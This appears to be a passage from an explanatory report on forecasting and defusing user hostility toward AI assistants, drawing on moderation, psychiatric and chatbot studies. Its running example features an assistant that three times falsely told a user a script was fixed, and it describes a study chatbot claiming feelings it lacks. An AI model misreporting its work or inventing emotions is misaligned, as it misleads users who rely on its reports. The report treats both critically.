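Information about the voice does get into the model. Luo and colleagues could inspect the internal states of two of the models, and they trained simple classifiers on those states to tell the two voices apart. The classifiers were right for 67% and 69% of pairs midway through the part that processes audio, but for only 61% and 54% at the point where the model begins its answer, and 54% is no better than chance. In some models, tone influenced the labels more when the words were frustrated too.

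A voice assistant could easily miss the frustration of a user who says "could you try that again" in a frustrated voice, because wording influenced the models' labels far more than tone did. Even when asked to judge only the tone of voice, the models labelled 40–75% of clips with frustrated wording and a neutral voice as frustrated. The wording had little effect on how well they solved the tasks. However, the experiment used synthetic voices in single requests, so it didn't test how real users sound after repeated failures.

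Written conversations can also go badly without any rude words. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, built GAUGE, a detector for chatbot replies that sound supportive but deepen a user's distress. Before choosing each word, a language model assigns a probability to every word it could use next. GAUGE tracks these probabilities for a list of emotional words, averages them over the reply, and compares the result with a pattern learned from conversations labelled safe or harmful. Because the model already computes these probabilities, GAUGE adds only 2–3% to the running time.

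Given one harmful and one safe conversation, GAUGE gave the harmful one the higher score 67% of the time. Three existing classifiers did so between 34% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a modest result, and it concerns harmful replies by the chatbot, not hostility from the user. Park and colleagues also warn that a sympathetic sentence such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" can set off the detector. That would be a drawback in an assistant trying to calm someone down, since acknowledging the person's feelings may be the right thing to do.

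### What carries over

How much of the forecasting research carries over depends on who is angry at whom. It applies most directly to the group chat, where colleagues argue with each other much as Wikipedia editors do. The email to the landlord is also part of a dispute between people, but the assistant sees only one side. Conversations in which the user gets angry at the assistant resemble the training data least.

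The basic method of updating a forecast after each message still works in conversations with an assistant. The probabilities and thresholds don't carry over, because the base rate of hostility is different and because thresholds transfer poorly even between similar settings. Yuan and colleagues found that a threshold set on one forum where people argue with each other can fail on another.

It is an open question whether a forecaster could at least rank conversations with an assistant by risk. Some evidence suggests that very different kinds of conversation share warning signs. *ConVAWG* (2026) trained models on synthetic dialogues between abusers and victims and tested them on two other collections. The best model ranked a positive example above a negative one 64% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. On the original dialogues, assuming that the next conversation would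 be as bad as the last one was quite accurate, but this method could never predict the sudden escalations that an early warning is meant to catch.

The wording cues that predict hostility between people, such as direct questions and talk about "you", need testing before an assistant relies on them. People routinely give assistants orders and ask them direct questions, such as "can you fix this?" A forecaster that treats these messages as warning signs could often raise false alarms. It might do better with signs specific to conversations with assistants, such as a third failed fix or a user repeating an instruction from the first message. The assistant could also use those signs to work out what to fix, whether or not the user was about to become hostile.

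## What happens when people in a tense discussion are warned early?

An early warning can go to the person about to speak or to a moderator. Someone who senses trouble can also join the conversation and try to calm it. Researchers and companies have tried all three in discussions between people, and an assistant could do any of them.

### A tool that warned people as they wrote

*Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) tested ConvoWizard, a browser extension, on ChangeMyView with the cooperation of the forum's moderators. When a user pressed "reply", the extension used CRAFT, the 2019 forecaster, to estimate the risk that the discussion would turn uncivil. If the estimate was above 55%, a box turned red and showed a warning that the discussion was getting tense.

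A second box rated the user's draft. Every five seconds, the tool recalculated the risk as if the user had already posted the draft, and showed whether the tension would rise or fall. The researchers worded the messages to avoid blaming anyone or telling users what to do.

In the first phase, 47 people used the tool for 30 days and then filled in a survey. Of the 35 who remembered seeing the draft box change, 27 (77%) found it at least somewhat useful, though nobody chose "very useful". Nineteen of the 35 said it had stopped them from posting something they might have regretted. That is hard to verify, but 32 of the 47 had at some point posted a comment on the forum that they later regretted as uncivil.

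In the survey, 29 of the 47 (62%) also said they had at least sometimes seen a warning about a draft that clearly wouldn't raise the tension. Only nine said this happened often or very often. Users were judging whether a draft seemed tense and couldn't know whether the conversation would have stayed civil without the warning, so these aren't false alarms in the forecasting sense. But warnings that seem wrong still cause problems. One participant stopped paying much attention to the draft box because its verdict kept changing.

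People trusted the tool's assessment of the whole discussion less than its assessment of their own draft. Twenty-two of the 47 thought they were better than the tool at telling whether a discussion was getting tense, while 15 thought they were better at assessing drafts.

### Slower and softer replies

The second phase was a 60-day randomised experiment that 14 people finished. The first time a participant replied under a post, the tool randomly turned its warnings on or off for that person under that post. The researchers then formed 334 pairs of replies, one written with the warnings and one without, matched by author and by the estimated risk of the discussion.

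| | Warnings off | Warnings on |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting time, at-risk discussions | 174.2 s | 189.5 s |
| Drafting time, other discussions | 124.3 s | 133.4 s |
| Trend in the draft's risk, at-risk discussions | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Trend in the draft's risk, other discussions | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Replies classed as formal, at-risk discussions | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Sentences that were questions, at-risk discussions | 15.3% | 20.4% |

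In at-risk discussions, people spent 9% longer (about 15 seconds) drafting their replies when they saw the warnings. Drafting time also rose by 7% in the other discussions, although that difference could be due to chance. Some of the delay may therefore come from having extra boxes to read, regardless of their content.

The trend is the correlation between time spent writing and the estimated risk of the draft. It would be +1 if the risk rose steadily and −1 if it fell steadily. In at-risk discussions, the risk tended to rise slightly as people wrote without warnings and to fall slightly when they had them. In the other discussions, it fell with or without warnings, but less consistently with them.

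Chang and colleagues didn't measure what happened after the reply, so these results don't show that fewer conversations derailed. The risk scores don't show it either, because they came from the same forecaster whose output the users could see. Anyone who kept editing until the red disappeared would lower the score, whether or not the other person would find the reply less offensive. One participant learned to avoid the word "you". Another kept rewording until the warning went away and felt that this usually made the replies too wishy-washy to change anyone's mind, which is a real loss on a forum that exists for that purpose.

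The experiment was also far too small to show whether warnings reduce attacks. If warnings cut the share of tense discussions that end in an attack from 10% to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 discussions with warnings and 3,200 without them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The participants had volunteered for a study about civility, so they were probably more willing than most people to reconsider a reply.

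### Prompts on Twitter

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a much larger trial at Twitter. This trial did measure how other people responded, but it tested detection of offensive language rather than prediction of hostility. When a program classed a user's reply as offensive, Twitter showed a prompt asking whether they wanted to review it before sending. Human raters had judged 95% of such replies toxic in an earlier check, so few of the prompts would have been mistaken.

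The trial ran for six weeks and included 219,052 users, half of whom could receive the prompt. That half sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the other half's 6.20. The total number of replies didn't differ significantly between the groups, which suggests that the prompt didn't drive people out of conversations.

People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. Of 100 edited replies examined, 37 had become less offensive, 60 were about as offensive as before and three were worse. In 18 of the 100, the user had only disguised a swear word, such as with asterisks. Overall, about one prompt in six led to a milder reply or none at all.

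The effect spread slightly to other people. Of the responses that prompted tweets received from users outside the trial, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% for similar tweets in the group without prompts. This supports the idea that warning one speaker can make the next one more civil, but it doesn't show how many whole conversations stayed civil as a result.

Prompts also became less effective with repetition. Users cancelled 11% of their replies the first time they saw the prompt, and a smaller share each time after that. Katsaros and colleagues recommend varying the wording and design. They also don't know how the prompt felt to people who thought they were defending themselves against an attack.

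### Nextdoor's forecasts and rewrites

In 2019 Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, introduced the Kindness Reminder, which appears when a program detects offensive language in a draft. Nextdoor reported that in early tests, one in five people who saw the reminder edited their comment, and negative comments fell by 20%.

In May 2022, Nextdoor added a reminder based on a forecast (Nextdoor, 2022). A model reads the whole comment thread, and if the discussion seems likely to become heated, a pop-up offers advice on tone before the neighbor has written anything. This is much closer to what an assistant would do with a forecast, because the person seeing the reminder may have been polite.

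Nextdoor's published highlights don't show whether the forecast-based reminder works. In its results for 2022, the company said that people edited or withheld their posts 36% of the time after a Kindness Reminder and nearly 30% of the time after a reminder about election-related posts, but it gave no figure for the forecast-based reminder. According to Engadget's *Nextdoor is trying to prevent neighbors from arguing about the midterms*, the election reminders could appear when the system either detected or anticipated hurtful language, so the 30% figure may include both kinds.

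Nextdoor later had a language model suggest a kinder version of the user's draft. In 2023, 26% of people who saw a rewritten version accepted it, according to Nextdoor. The company also said that the old and new reminders together reduced rule-breaking content by 15%. Its announcement doesn't describe the comparison behind that figure or separate the effect of the suggested rewrites from that of a plain reminder.

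Nextdoor's *Transparency Report 2024* (2024) adds that only 0.16% of people who encountered the new reminder sent feedback about problems such as a change in meaning. The company took this as a sign of high satisfaction, but people who dislike a suggestion can ignore it, and about three in four who saw a rewritten draft didn't use it. The reminders were still running in 2025, when Nextdoor (2026) says they "helped neighbors resolve conflicts before they started", though its announcement gives no figures for this.

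### Advice on tone

A writing assistant can give advice on tone even when nobody is being offensive. In *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg (2026) asked 1,532 people in the UK to imagine negotiating with a bicycle repair shop and write it a one-sentence message. An assistant then advised them to sound friendlier to make a good impression, or more assertive to get a better offer. For some participants, a classifier first assessed the message's tone and recommended changing it. The others received advice chosen at random.

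Across two experiments, 57–58% of people chose to revise their message when the advice responded to what they had written, compared with 36–40% of those who received random advice. Participants showed no preference for advice to be friendlier. In the second experiment, they were slightly more likely to revise when told to sound assertive.

The researchers then showed original and revised messages to 408 other people, who imagined they were the shop. They liked the senders of the friendlier versions more, and their willingness to work with the customer again rose from about 3.8 to about 4.6 on a nine-point scale. It made no difference whether the advice had come from the classifier or been chosen at random.

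The advice to sound assertive backfired. Readers said they were less willing to make concessions after reading the tougher versions. Their average rating fell from 5.2 to 4.7 with the classifier's advice and from 5.2 to 4.2 with the random advice. The user whose email to the landlord gets nastier with each draft may also make concessions less likely. But the readers were rating single sentences in an imaginary negotiation, with no money at stake, and a landlord who has kept a deposit may react differently from a shop that is still trying to win a customer.

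Hagedorn and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues, in which people chatted using software that suggested ready-made replies. When someone used positive suggestions, the conversation became more positive and their partner rated them as more cooperative. Merely having the suggestions available didn't have this effect. So help with wording can change how another person responds, at least when the speaker accepts it.

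### Alerting a moderator

A forecaster can alert someone responsible for the discussion instead of warning the speaker. For *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators, who are volunteers elected by other editors and can block users. They also gave the administrators a prototype that used CRAFT to rank live discussions from eight talk pages by risk, with arrows showing whether the risk was rising or falling.

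Five of the nine administrators said that the scores and arrows would help them find discussions to watch. There are too many discussions for anyone to follow, and Wikipedia offered no easy way to get updates about a single one. The administrators were also often unsure of their own forecasts. Four felt able to predict trouble anywhere on Wikipedia, but four others could do so only in specific situations and with little confidence. The last could do so only on a few topics, among people they knew. Many therefore preferred to defer, watching a discussion before stepping in.

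One administrator said they would trust a tool that highlighted a heated discussion, but would be less inclined to trust one that told them to block a person. It is unclear how many of the others shared this view. Five of the nine wanted information about the participants, such as their usernames or past activity. Schluger and colleagues advise against building profiles from people's past risk scores, because a biased forecaster could repeatedly single out people from marginalised groups.

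Even a correct forecast doesn't show who is responsible for the hostility. The administrators described editors who stay polite but keep pressing their point until someone else gets angry. A moderator who looks only at the angry comment may punish the person who was provoked. In the shared channel where two colleagues are sniping at each other, an assistant could make the same mistake by asking only the angrier one to calm down.

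The interviews also pointed to a harm that a forecast of attacks doesn't measure. One administrator looked at a discussion with a high risk score and expected the last speaker to leave in anger without commenting again. Wikipedia would then lose an editor even though no attack took place.

### Stepping into the conversation

When administrators do act early, they use informal methods, because Wikipedia's rules allow formal sanctions only after an offence. Some join the discussion as another participant and bring it back to the article. Others leave a single neutral comment that responds to each side's concerns, or post a general reminder to discuss the content rather than the other editors.

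One administrator found that a polite comment from a third party, especially an administrator, usually brought people back to the topic. Another had largely given up on stepping in early because editors took it as a threat: "the assumed context is that you're getting ready to sanction them". This administrator found public requests to cool down particularly ineffective, and sometimes wrote privately to someone they knew instead. These are the recollections of nine people found through one another's recommendations, so they can't show which method works better. But they suggest that the same early comment can come across as help or as a warning, depending on who makes it and what power they have.

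### Which of these resembles an assistant's steering?

The closest match depends on the setting and on what the assistant does. If the assistant predicts a high risk of hostility from the user whose script has crashed three times and quietly rewrites its fourth reply, it is in the position of a ConvoWizard user who sees a warning and rewords a draft. Like ConvoWizard, it could estimate the risk with and without its planned reply. The assistant's user never sees a warning, so they can't resent it or learn to ignore it.

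ConvoWizard's main finding, which suggests that people change their wording when warned, is less useful here, though, because getting a language model to change its wording is easy. It matters more whether the new wording keeps the user civil, and the experiment didn't measure that effect even in conversations between people. An assistant that edits its reply until the estimated risk falls could also produce wishy-washy replies, as one participant did. With the broken script, for example, it might apologize more gently but repeat the wrong date format.

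If the assistant tells the user that the conversation is getting tense, its role is closer to that of the administrators who step in. But the administrator who succeeded was an outsider to the dispute, whereas the assistant caused this one. None of these studies tested a warning from the party the person was angry with. If the assistant can also end the conversation, the user may take a remark about tension as the first step towards ending it.

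An assistant in a group chat is more like the administrators, because it can comment as a third party, write to one person privately or alert whoever runs the channel. Handing a frustrated customer over to a human agent is also a kind of alert. In both cases, the interviews support giving the human the conversation itself and letting them judge who is at fault.

The email to the landlord best matches the studies of warnings to speakers, because the user is about to send a message to someone else. The assistant can point out the harsh parts or offer a milder version, which the user is free to reject. The assistant may not need a forecast, because once the draft calls the landlord a crook, it can respond to words already written, as Twitter's prompt did.

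## What do professional de-escalators do, and does it work?

Emergency staff, police negotiators and counsellors learn similar methods for dealing with people who are angry or close to it. They listen, find something to agree with and leave the person a choice. The evidence that these methods work is weaker than their popularity suggests. The most useful studies come from psychiatric wards, where nurses have forecast aggression and acted on the forecast, as an assistant would.

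### What emergency staff learn

In 2012, the American Association for Emergency Psychiatry's Project BETA published *Verbal De-escalation of the Agitated Patient*, a consensus statement by Richmond, Berlin and colleagues on managing agitation without force. The paper describes the aim as helping patients calm themselves, because "calming the patient" suggests that one side dominates and the other submits.

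Staff start by staying at least two arm's lengths from the patient and keeping their hands visible. Only one person talks, since several voices can confuse the patient and make things worse. That person uses short sentences and simple words, because a very agitated patient may not be able to take in much else.

Next, they find out what the patient wants. Richmond and colleagues recommend asking even when the request may be refused, and telling the patient that it may be. They also recommend assuming that what the patient says is true and trying to imagine what it could be true *of*, which makes it easier to listen without judging.

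Then staff look for something they can honestly agree with. There are three ways to do this:

- They can agree with the facts. If a patient is angry after three failed attempts to draw blood, the next nurse can say that yes, it has been three times, and ask to try.
- They can agree with a principle. A nurse who doesn't know whether the police treated a patient badly can still say that everyone deserves respect.
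- They can agree with the odds, for example by saying that other people would probably be upset by such a long wait too.

If none of these is possible, they agree to disagree.

Staff also set limits plainly, without making them sound like threats, and offer choices they can deliver. The clinician listens, agrees where possible and says what they would like the patient to do, and may repeat this cycle a dozen times. Richmond and colleagues estimate that even this takes ten minutes at most, and that five minutes is often enough.

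The right approach also depends on why the person is hostile. Someone who feels cheated or humiliated wants to be heard, so staff should acknowledge the anger. Someone who uses threats to get what they want isn't driven by emotion, so sympathy is irrelevant. Others are angry at the world and enjoy getting a reaction, so staff should show no emotion and keep returning to the available options. A forecaster that outputs only a probability of hostility doesn't distinguish between these cases.

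The advice is based mainly on experience. Richmond and colleagues found few studies of verbal de-escalation, and those studies rarely described specific techniques or showed whether the techniques worked. The group therefore relied largely on its own consensus.

### Negotiators and counsellors

Police crisis negotiators work in a similar order. In the FBI's training model, they begin with active listening, then show empathy and build rapport, and only then try to influence what the person does. Before that point, they ask open questions, repeat the person's last few words and name the emotion they think they hear. They do much of this to slow things down, since a person who is still talking has not yet done anything irreversible.

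Counsellors use a similar technique called "rolling with resistance". It comes from motivational interviewing, which William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for people who are unsure about changing a habit such as drinking. When a client says that the drinking isn't a problem, the counsellor doesn't argue, but might reflect the remark back ("so this seems like a fuss about nothing") and ask what the client thinks of the case for changing.

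The reasoning is that people who are unsure about changing already know both sides of the argument. If the counsellor argues for change, the client ends up arguing against it, and people tend to become more committed to a position as they defend it. Miller and Rollnick later dropped the term "resistance", partly because it implied that the problem lay with the client. They now use "discord" for friction between client and counsellor, which the counsellor may well have caused.

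The email to the landlord is a good place to use this. If the assistant says the draft is too harsh, the user may argue at length that the landlord deserves it, and end up angrier. The assistant could instead acknowledge that the landlord has kept the user's money and ask what the email is supposed to achieve. If the user answers "get my deposit back", they have their own reason to take out the word "crook".

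### Scoring patients for risk

These techniques are mostly for people who are already upset. To act earlier, many psychiatric wards use the Brøset Violence Checklist. Nurses note whether a patient is confused, irritable or boisterous, makes verbal or physical threats, or attacks objects, and use the number of signs to predict violence within the next day.

A randomised trial in German-speaking Switzerland tested whether using such forecasts reduces aggression. Between 2002 and 2004, nurses scored new patients twice a day for their first three days, using a version of the checklist that added the nurse's overall impression. The form expressed each score as a plain frequency and included a recommended response for high scores.

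| Score | Patients who attack someone in the next shift | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | None |
| 4–6 | About 1 in 100 | None |
| 7–9 | 1 in 10 | Staff discuss preventive measures from a list |
| 10–12 | 1 in 4 | The whole team discusses whether to act at once |

The list ranged from a conversation or a walk outdoors to medication, seclusion (locking the patient alone in a room) and physical restraint. Even at the highest scores, three out of four patients would not attack anyone during the next shift. The forecast was good enough to justify a conversation or a walk, but it would have been a poor reason to restrain everyone who scored above ten.

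The four wards randomly assigned to use the checklist had 1.33 severe incidents per 100 patient days in the three months before they started using it and 0.78 in the three months after, a fall of 41%. On the five control wards, the rate fell by 15%, from 1.12 to 0.95. Coercive measures such as forced medication and seclusion fell by 27% on the checklist wards and rose by 10% on the control wards. Severe incidents fell by 52% on five more wards that had asked to use the checklist without being randomised. The fall may have been larger there because the staff were keener.

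This is encouraging, but the trial randomised only nine wards. The four checklist wards started with more aggression, so some of their improvement may have been a return to normal after a bad spell. All four had rated aggression as a big or very big problem, compared with two of the five control wards. Staff knew which group they were in, and nobody recorded what they did in response to the scores, so the benefit could have come from the forecasts, the list of ideas or staff simply paying more attention. The most severe incidents did not become rarer.

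A later trial on four wards in Rotterdam had a larger effect. On two of the wards, nurses scored every patient daily, using Brøset and other scales, and discussed the results as a team. Aggressive incidents fell from 4.9 to 1.7 a week on those wards and rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9, on the two control wards. Patients spent less time in seclusion, although staff used it about as often. However, all four wards belonged to one hospital, and the nurses who scored the patients also recorded the incidents, so their expectations could have influenced both.

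The effect is less clear in Denmark. *Aggression in Psychiatric Wards* (Hvidhjelm, Sestoft and colleagues, 2016) compared seven wards that introduced the checklist with eight that didn't. The odds of aggression were 45% lower with the checklist, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 79% lower to 43% higher, so the checklist may have greatly reduced aggression, made no difference or increased it somewhat.

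The checklist also gives low scores before some injuries. *Aligning Assessment With Intervention*, a report on a hospital's attempt to use the scores better, describes 107 injuries there. In 40 of them the patient had scored zero, the lowest possible risk, and in another 16 the patient had scored one. Some of those scores may have been wrong because nurses filled in the checklist carelessly. But staff who relaxed whenever the score was low would have been unprepared for about half of these injuries.

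### Matching the response to the risk

An Australian trial came closer to testing the response to a forecast separately from the forecast itself. Griffith, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *A Clinical Decision Support System to Prevent Aggression and Reduce Restrictive Practices*, studied 77 patients in two men's units at a secure hospital in Melbourne. Nurses on both units used a computerised seven-item checklist, similar to Brøset, to rate each patient's risk for the next 24 hours. For two months, one unit's software also recommended what to do at each level of risk. After a two-month break, the units swapped roles.

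With the recommendations, the odds that a patient would be aggressive on a given day were 44% lower (95% confidence interval: 30% to 55%), and the odds that nurses would give extra medication to control behaviour were 36% lower. The nurses had the forecast either way, so the difference came from the recommendations or from the two training sessions that came with them. But the study covered only two units, and everyone knew which one had the recommendations. Physical attacks were too rare to analyse, so the result is mainly about verbal aggression.

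The software recommended distraction and one-to-one contact for low-risk patients, and added verbal de-escalation for those at moderate risk. It classed limit setting, which meant explaining the rules, as unsuitable at both levels because earlier research had found that some responses raise the risk of aggression when the patient's score is low or moderate. It also classed reassurance as unsuitable at moderate risk, but ruled out no responses at high risk.

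This seems to conflict with the usual training, which includes setting limits. A 2026 review, *Verbal de-escalation techniques for the prevention and management of workplace violence*, lists limit setting first among its techniques and associates it with less agitation. The two are compatible if limits help with someone who is already out of control but annoy someone who isn't. In that case, an assistant that responds to a forecast of hostility by reminding a civil user to be respectful would be setting limits too early and could annoy the user.

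The Melbourne trial didn't test the warning against early limits, though. The software recommended suitable responses but didn't advise against the others, and during the trial nurses used limit setting and nearly every other response except medication more often. Aggression still fell, so the trial supports using more of the gentle responses early, but the case against early limits depends on the older research.

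### Calming everyone, without a forecast

The Safewards programme changes how staff treat every patient, so it needs no forecasts. Its ten measures are based on the theory that much ward conflict starts with things staff can influence. For example, staff agree on standards of behaviour with the patients and say something good about each patient at every shift handover. They also keep a box of calming objects on the ward, and they look out for bad news that a patient is about to receive so that someone can talk it through promptly.

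In *Reducing conflict and containment rates on acute psychiatric wards*, Bowers, James and colleagues (2015) tested the whole package on 31 wards at 15 English hospitals. The control wards got a staff health programme, with pedometers and healthy snacks. The researchers told both groups to expect less conflict, so enthusiasm alone should have helped both equally.

On shifts with at least one incident, Safewards led to 15% fewer conflicts, such as aggression, self-harm and attempts to abscond. It also reduced coercive and restrictive measures by 23.2%, a figure that *Corrigendum to "Reducing conflict and containment rates on acute psychiatric wards"* (Bowers, James and colleagues, 2016) corrected from 26.4%. Safewards seems to have stopped bad shifts from getting worse, but the share of shifts with no incidents didn't change significantly.

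The biggest weakness is that staff returned fewer than half of the forms during the final phase. Bowers and colleagues calculated that the reduction in conflict would disappear only if the Safewards shifts without forms each had about two more incidents than the returned forms suggested. That is a fairly large difference, but staff are most likely to skip a form on a busy, bad shift.

Later results are mixed. Karlsson, Björkdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Safewards on Aggression and Coercion*, followed nine Swedish wards for up to two years and found no significant fall in aggression or coercive measures. But no ward introduced more than five of the ten Safewards interventions, so the study tested how Safewards works in ordinary conditions more than it tested the full programme.

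For an assistant, Safewards is the main alternative to forecasting. If an assistant can prevent anger by reading the user's first message carefully and checking a script before saying it is fixed, it can do both for every user without worrying about false alarms. A forecast is useful only for steps that require too many resources or are too intrusive to use every time.

### Does training help?

Hospitals usually rely on training courses, and individual studies report better results than careful reviews do. *Trauma-informed Care Training in Trauma and Emergency Medicine* describes a four-hour course based on Project BETA, after which one emergency department used restraints significantly less. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and hospitals often change several things at once. The hospital in *Reducing physical assaults on residents through implementation of project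 BETA* introduced new safety policies around the same time as the training.

The review *Preventing Violence against Healthcare Workers in Hospital Settings* found that violence became less frequent in 10 of 12 studies, but most of the studies were low quality. Clinical guidelines still recommend trying verbal de-escalation first with agitated patients. According to *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation*, that recommendation rests more on expert opinion than on firm results.

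Cochrane, an organisation that publishes strict reviews of medical evidence, is more sceptical. Its 2020 review of nine studies concluded that education and training for health workers may not reduce aggression at all, although they may improve staff's knowledge and attitudes. It rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. A 2017 Cochrane review of de-escalation for people who are aggressive because of psychosis found no randomised trials that qualified, so whether it works for them remains an open question.

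The most encouraging result on training comes from ICAT, a Police Executive Research Forum course that teaches officers to slow down, keep their distance and talk when someone is in crisis but has no gun. Robin Engel and colleagues studied its introduction in Louisville, Kentucky, where groups of officers took the course at different times, which let the researchers compare trained officers with those still waiting. After training, uses of force fell by about 28%, injuries to members of the public by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%.

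Those are large effects for a training course, and injuries are harder to misreport than attitudes. But the study covered only one department, and ICAT teaches tactics as well as communication. Officers learn to use distance and cover to gain time, so the fall in force could be due as much to standing further back as to what they said.

### Angry people and chatbots

None of this research involves software doing the talking. Two studies of chatbots do, and they seem to point in different directions.

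In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih (2026) asked 1,208 employed Americans to describe something that had made them angry at work. Each person then discussed it with a partner who tried to help them see it differently (a technique called reappraisal), for instance by suggesting that a rude colleague might have troubles at home. Every partner was GPT-4o, but about half of the participants believed they were talking to a human expert. For some participants in each group, the chatbot also validated their feelings in every reply by naming the emotion, treating it as legitimate and claiming to share it.

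| Partner, as described to the participant | Fall in anger without validation | Fall in anger with validation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| Human expert | 1.24 | 1.49 |

Participants rated their anger from 1 to 7, and the average before the chat was 5.31. Anger fell by about a quarter of a point more when the AI validated participants' feelings than when it didn't, a small but statistically significant difference. Validation by the AI made no significant difference to negative feelings in general. Because everyone had a chat, the experiment can't show how much anger would have faded without one.

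UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* reports that a validating bot performed about as well as a human expert who stuck to the facts, but the expert was the same model under a human name. The comparison shows how much people discount help when they know it comes from a machine, but not how the bot would compare with a real counsellor.

Another problem with copying the method is that the researchers' instructions included lines such as "I can't help but feel a bit hurt as well". An assistant that says this about a user's bad day is making a claim about itself that it may have no grounds for. Richmond and colleagues warn that patients may become angrier if they sense that a clinician is faking empathy. An assistant can treat a feeling as reasonable without claiming to share it, but the experiment didn't test the two separately.

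*Blame the Bot* (Cammy Crolic and colleagues, 2022) exam​ines how angry customers respond to human-like chatbots, using conversations with a telecommunications company's chatbot and four experiments. Customers who arrived angry were less satisfied, and thought less of the company, when the chatbot seemed more human, for example because it had a name and a face. Customers who weren't angry didn't react this way. The researchers think a human-like chatbot raises expectations of what it can do, and angry customers react badly when it falls short. Telling people beforehand not to expect too much reduced the effect.

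The difference in what people were angry about can explain the two results. Li and Shih's participants were angry about a past event that had nothing to do with the chatbot. The chatbot could only offer them a better way of looking at it, and some warmth made that easier to accept. Crolic and colleagues' customers had a problem that they expected the company to solve. When they didn't get a solution, the chatbot's human manner made the failure more disappointing.

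### Repair first

The user whose script has crashed three times is in the same position as Crolic's customers, with the added grievance that the assistant caused the problem. The assistant therefore has good reason to fix the fault before naming the user's feelings. In the example of the three failed blood draws, the nurse confirms the fact that the patient is angry about and moves straight to a new attempt, without discussing the anger. The assistant could likewise admit in one sentence that it misread the dates, then give the corrected script, which the user can check by running it.

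If the assistant opens with "I can see how frustrating this is", the user has to read another sentence to find out whether anything has changed. After three false claims of success, they have little reason to expect that it has. Most of the apologies that Zeng and colleagues studied had the same weakness because they offered no fix. But nobody has directly compared opening with sympathy to opening with the repair, so putting the repair first is an inference from these studies.

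When the assistant can't find the fault, it can use other parts of the professional method. It can ask what the user needs the monthly totals for, in case there is a simpler way to get them. It can offer a real choice, such as trying a different approach or adding up the sales directly from the file. It should also say plainly what it doesn't know, since Richmond and colleagues tell staff never to promise something they can't provide.

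With the email to the landlord, the assistant can start with acknowledgement, because the user is angry at someone else and the assistant has nothing of its own to repair. This is closer to the situation in Li and Shih's experiment. In the group chat, a private message to each colleague fits the advice to keep bystanders away from a confrontation better than a public remark does.

Much of the professional method depends on being in the room. An assistant that communicates in text can't keep a safe distance, show its hands or speak in a calm voice. Richmond and colleagues attribute about 90% of emotional information to body language and tone. That figure is hard to take literally, but they clearly don't expect words alone to calm a patient. Repetition doesn't carry over well either. Clinicians repeat themselves because a very agitated patient may not take in the message the first time, whereas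 the user with the broken script understood the first "it's fixed" and is angry because they have heard it three times.

Professional de-escalators also face higher stakes and have more power than an AI assistant. On a ward, a missed warning can mean a broken jaw, so it makes sense to respond to many patients who would never have attacked anyone. A nurse also has a team that can restrain the patient, and a police officer can make an arrest. It is hard to know how much of the calming comes from their words and how much from both sides knowing that restraint or arrest is possible. An assistant can at most end the conversation, which the user can also do.

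## Can expecting hostility bring it about?

A forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true because someone acted on it. In a conversation with an assistant, this could happen in five steps:

1. The forecaster gives a high probability of hostility.
2. The assistant becomes guarded, or corrects the user's manner.
3. The user notices and resents it.
4. The user insults the assistant.
5. The log shows a high forecast followed by an insult, so the forecast looks correct.

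Suppose the user with the broken script complains about the third failed fix, and the forecast rises above the threshold. The assistant replies that it wants to help, but that they should keep the conversation respectful. The user, who hasn't been disrespectful, then calls the assistant a useless piece of garbage. Anyone who reads the log later will count the forecast as correct, even though the reprimand may have provoked the insult.

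If the assistant responds to the forecast only by rereading the first message, the user has nothing to resent. Even if the assistant's tone changes, the user may not turn hostile, because they may not notice the change, may think it fair, or may close the window. But people sometimes resent early steps, like the Wikipedia editors who took an administrator's early arrival as a threat.

### The noise weapon

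Psychologists call the human version behavioural confirmation. One person acts on a belief about another, and this treatment draws out behaviour that fits the belief. In *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) produced this effect in a laboratory with 108 male students, in groups of three strangers. Two of the three first competed to react faster to a signal. They took turns controlling a "noise weapon", which sent the opponent noise at one of six levels, from inoffensive to very irritating. The researchers measured hostility by the level chosen.

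Before the game, one player read a questionnaire that his opponent had supposedly filled in. The researchers had written two versions, one describing a cruel, aggressive man who loved contact sports and the other a kind, passive man who enjoyed poetry and sailing. They chose one at random, so the questionnaire contained no information about the real opponent.

Of the players who expected a hostile opponent, 61% chose noise levels that averaged in the upper half of the scale, compared with 28% of those who expected a gentle one. Their opponents, who knew nothing about the label, responded in kind, with noise levels averaging about 4.0 if they were labeled hostile and 3.1 if they were labeled gentle. Afterwards, players who had read the hostile label rated their opponents as more aggressive by nature. One of them explained, "I was just playing his game." These players seem to have overlooked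 their own part in the hostility.

The labelled player then faced the third student, who had read nothing about him. Whether the hostility carried over depended on how the labelled player understood his own behaviour. The researchers had encouraged some players to see their choice of noise as an expression of their personality, and others to see it as a reaction to their opponent.

| Average noise sent to the new opponent | Hostile label | Gentle label |
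|---|---|---|
| Players encouraged to see it as their personality | 4.30 | 2.70 |
| Players encouraged to see it as a reaction | 3.35 | 3.77 |

In the personality group, the difference was there from the first round, before the new opponent had sent any noise. In the other group, the label no longer had a reliable effect.

The experiment was small, with about nine groups of students in each of the four conditions. The game also gave both players a weapon and a reason to use it, which made retaliation likely, and a blast of noise is much easier to notice than an assistant's cool tone. If the result extends to assistants, a remark about the user's manner ("you seem hostile") is riskier than one about the situation ("three fixes have failed"), because it encourages the user to see the anger as part of who they are.

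### Expectations outside awareness

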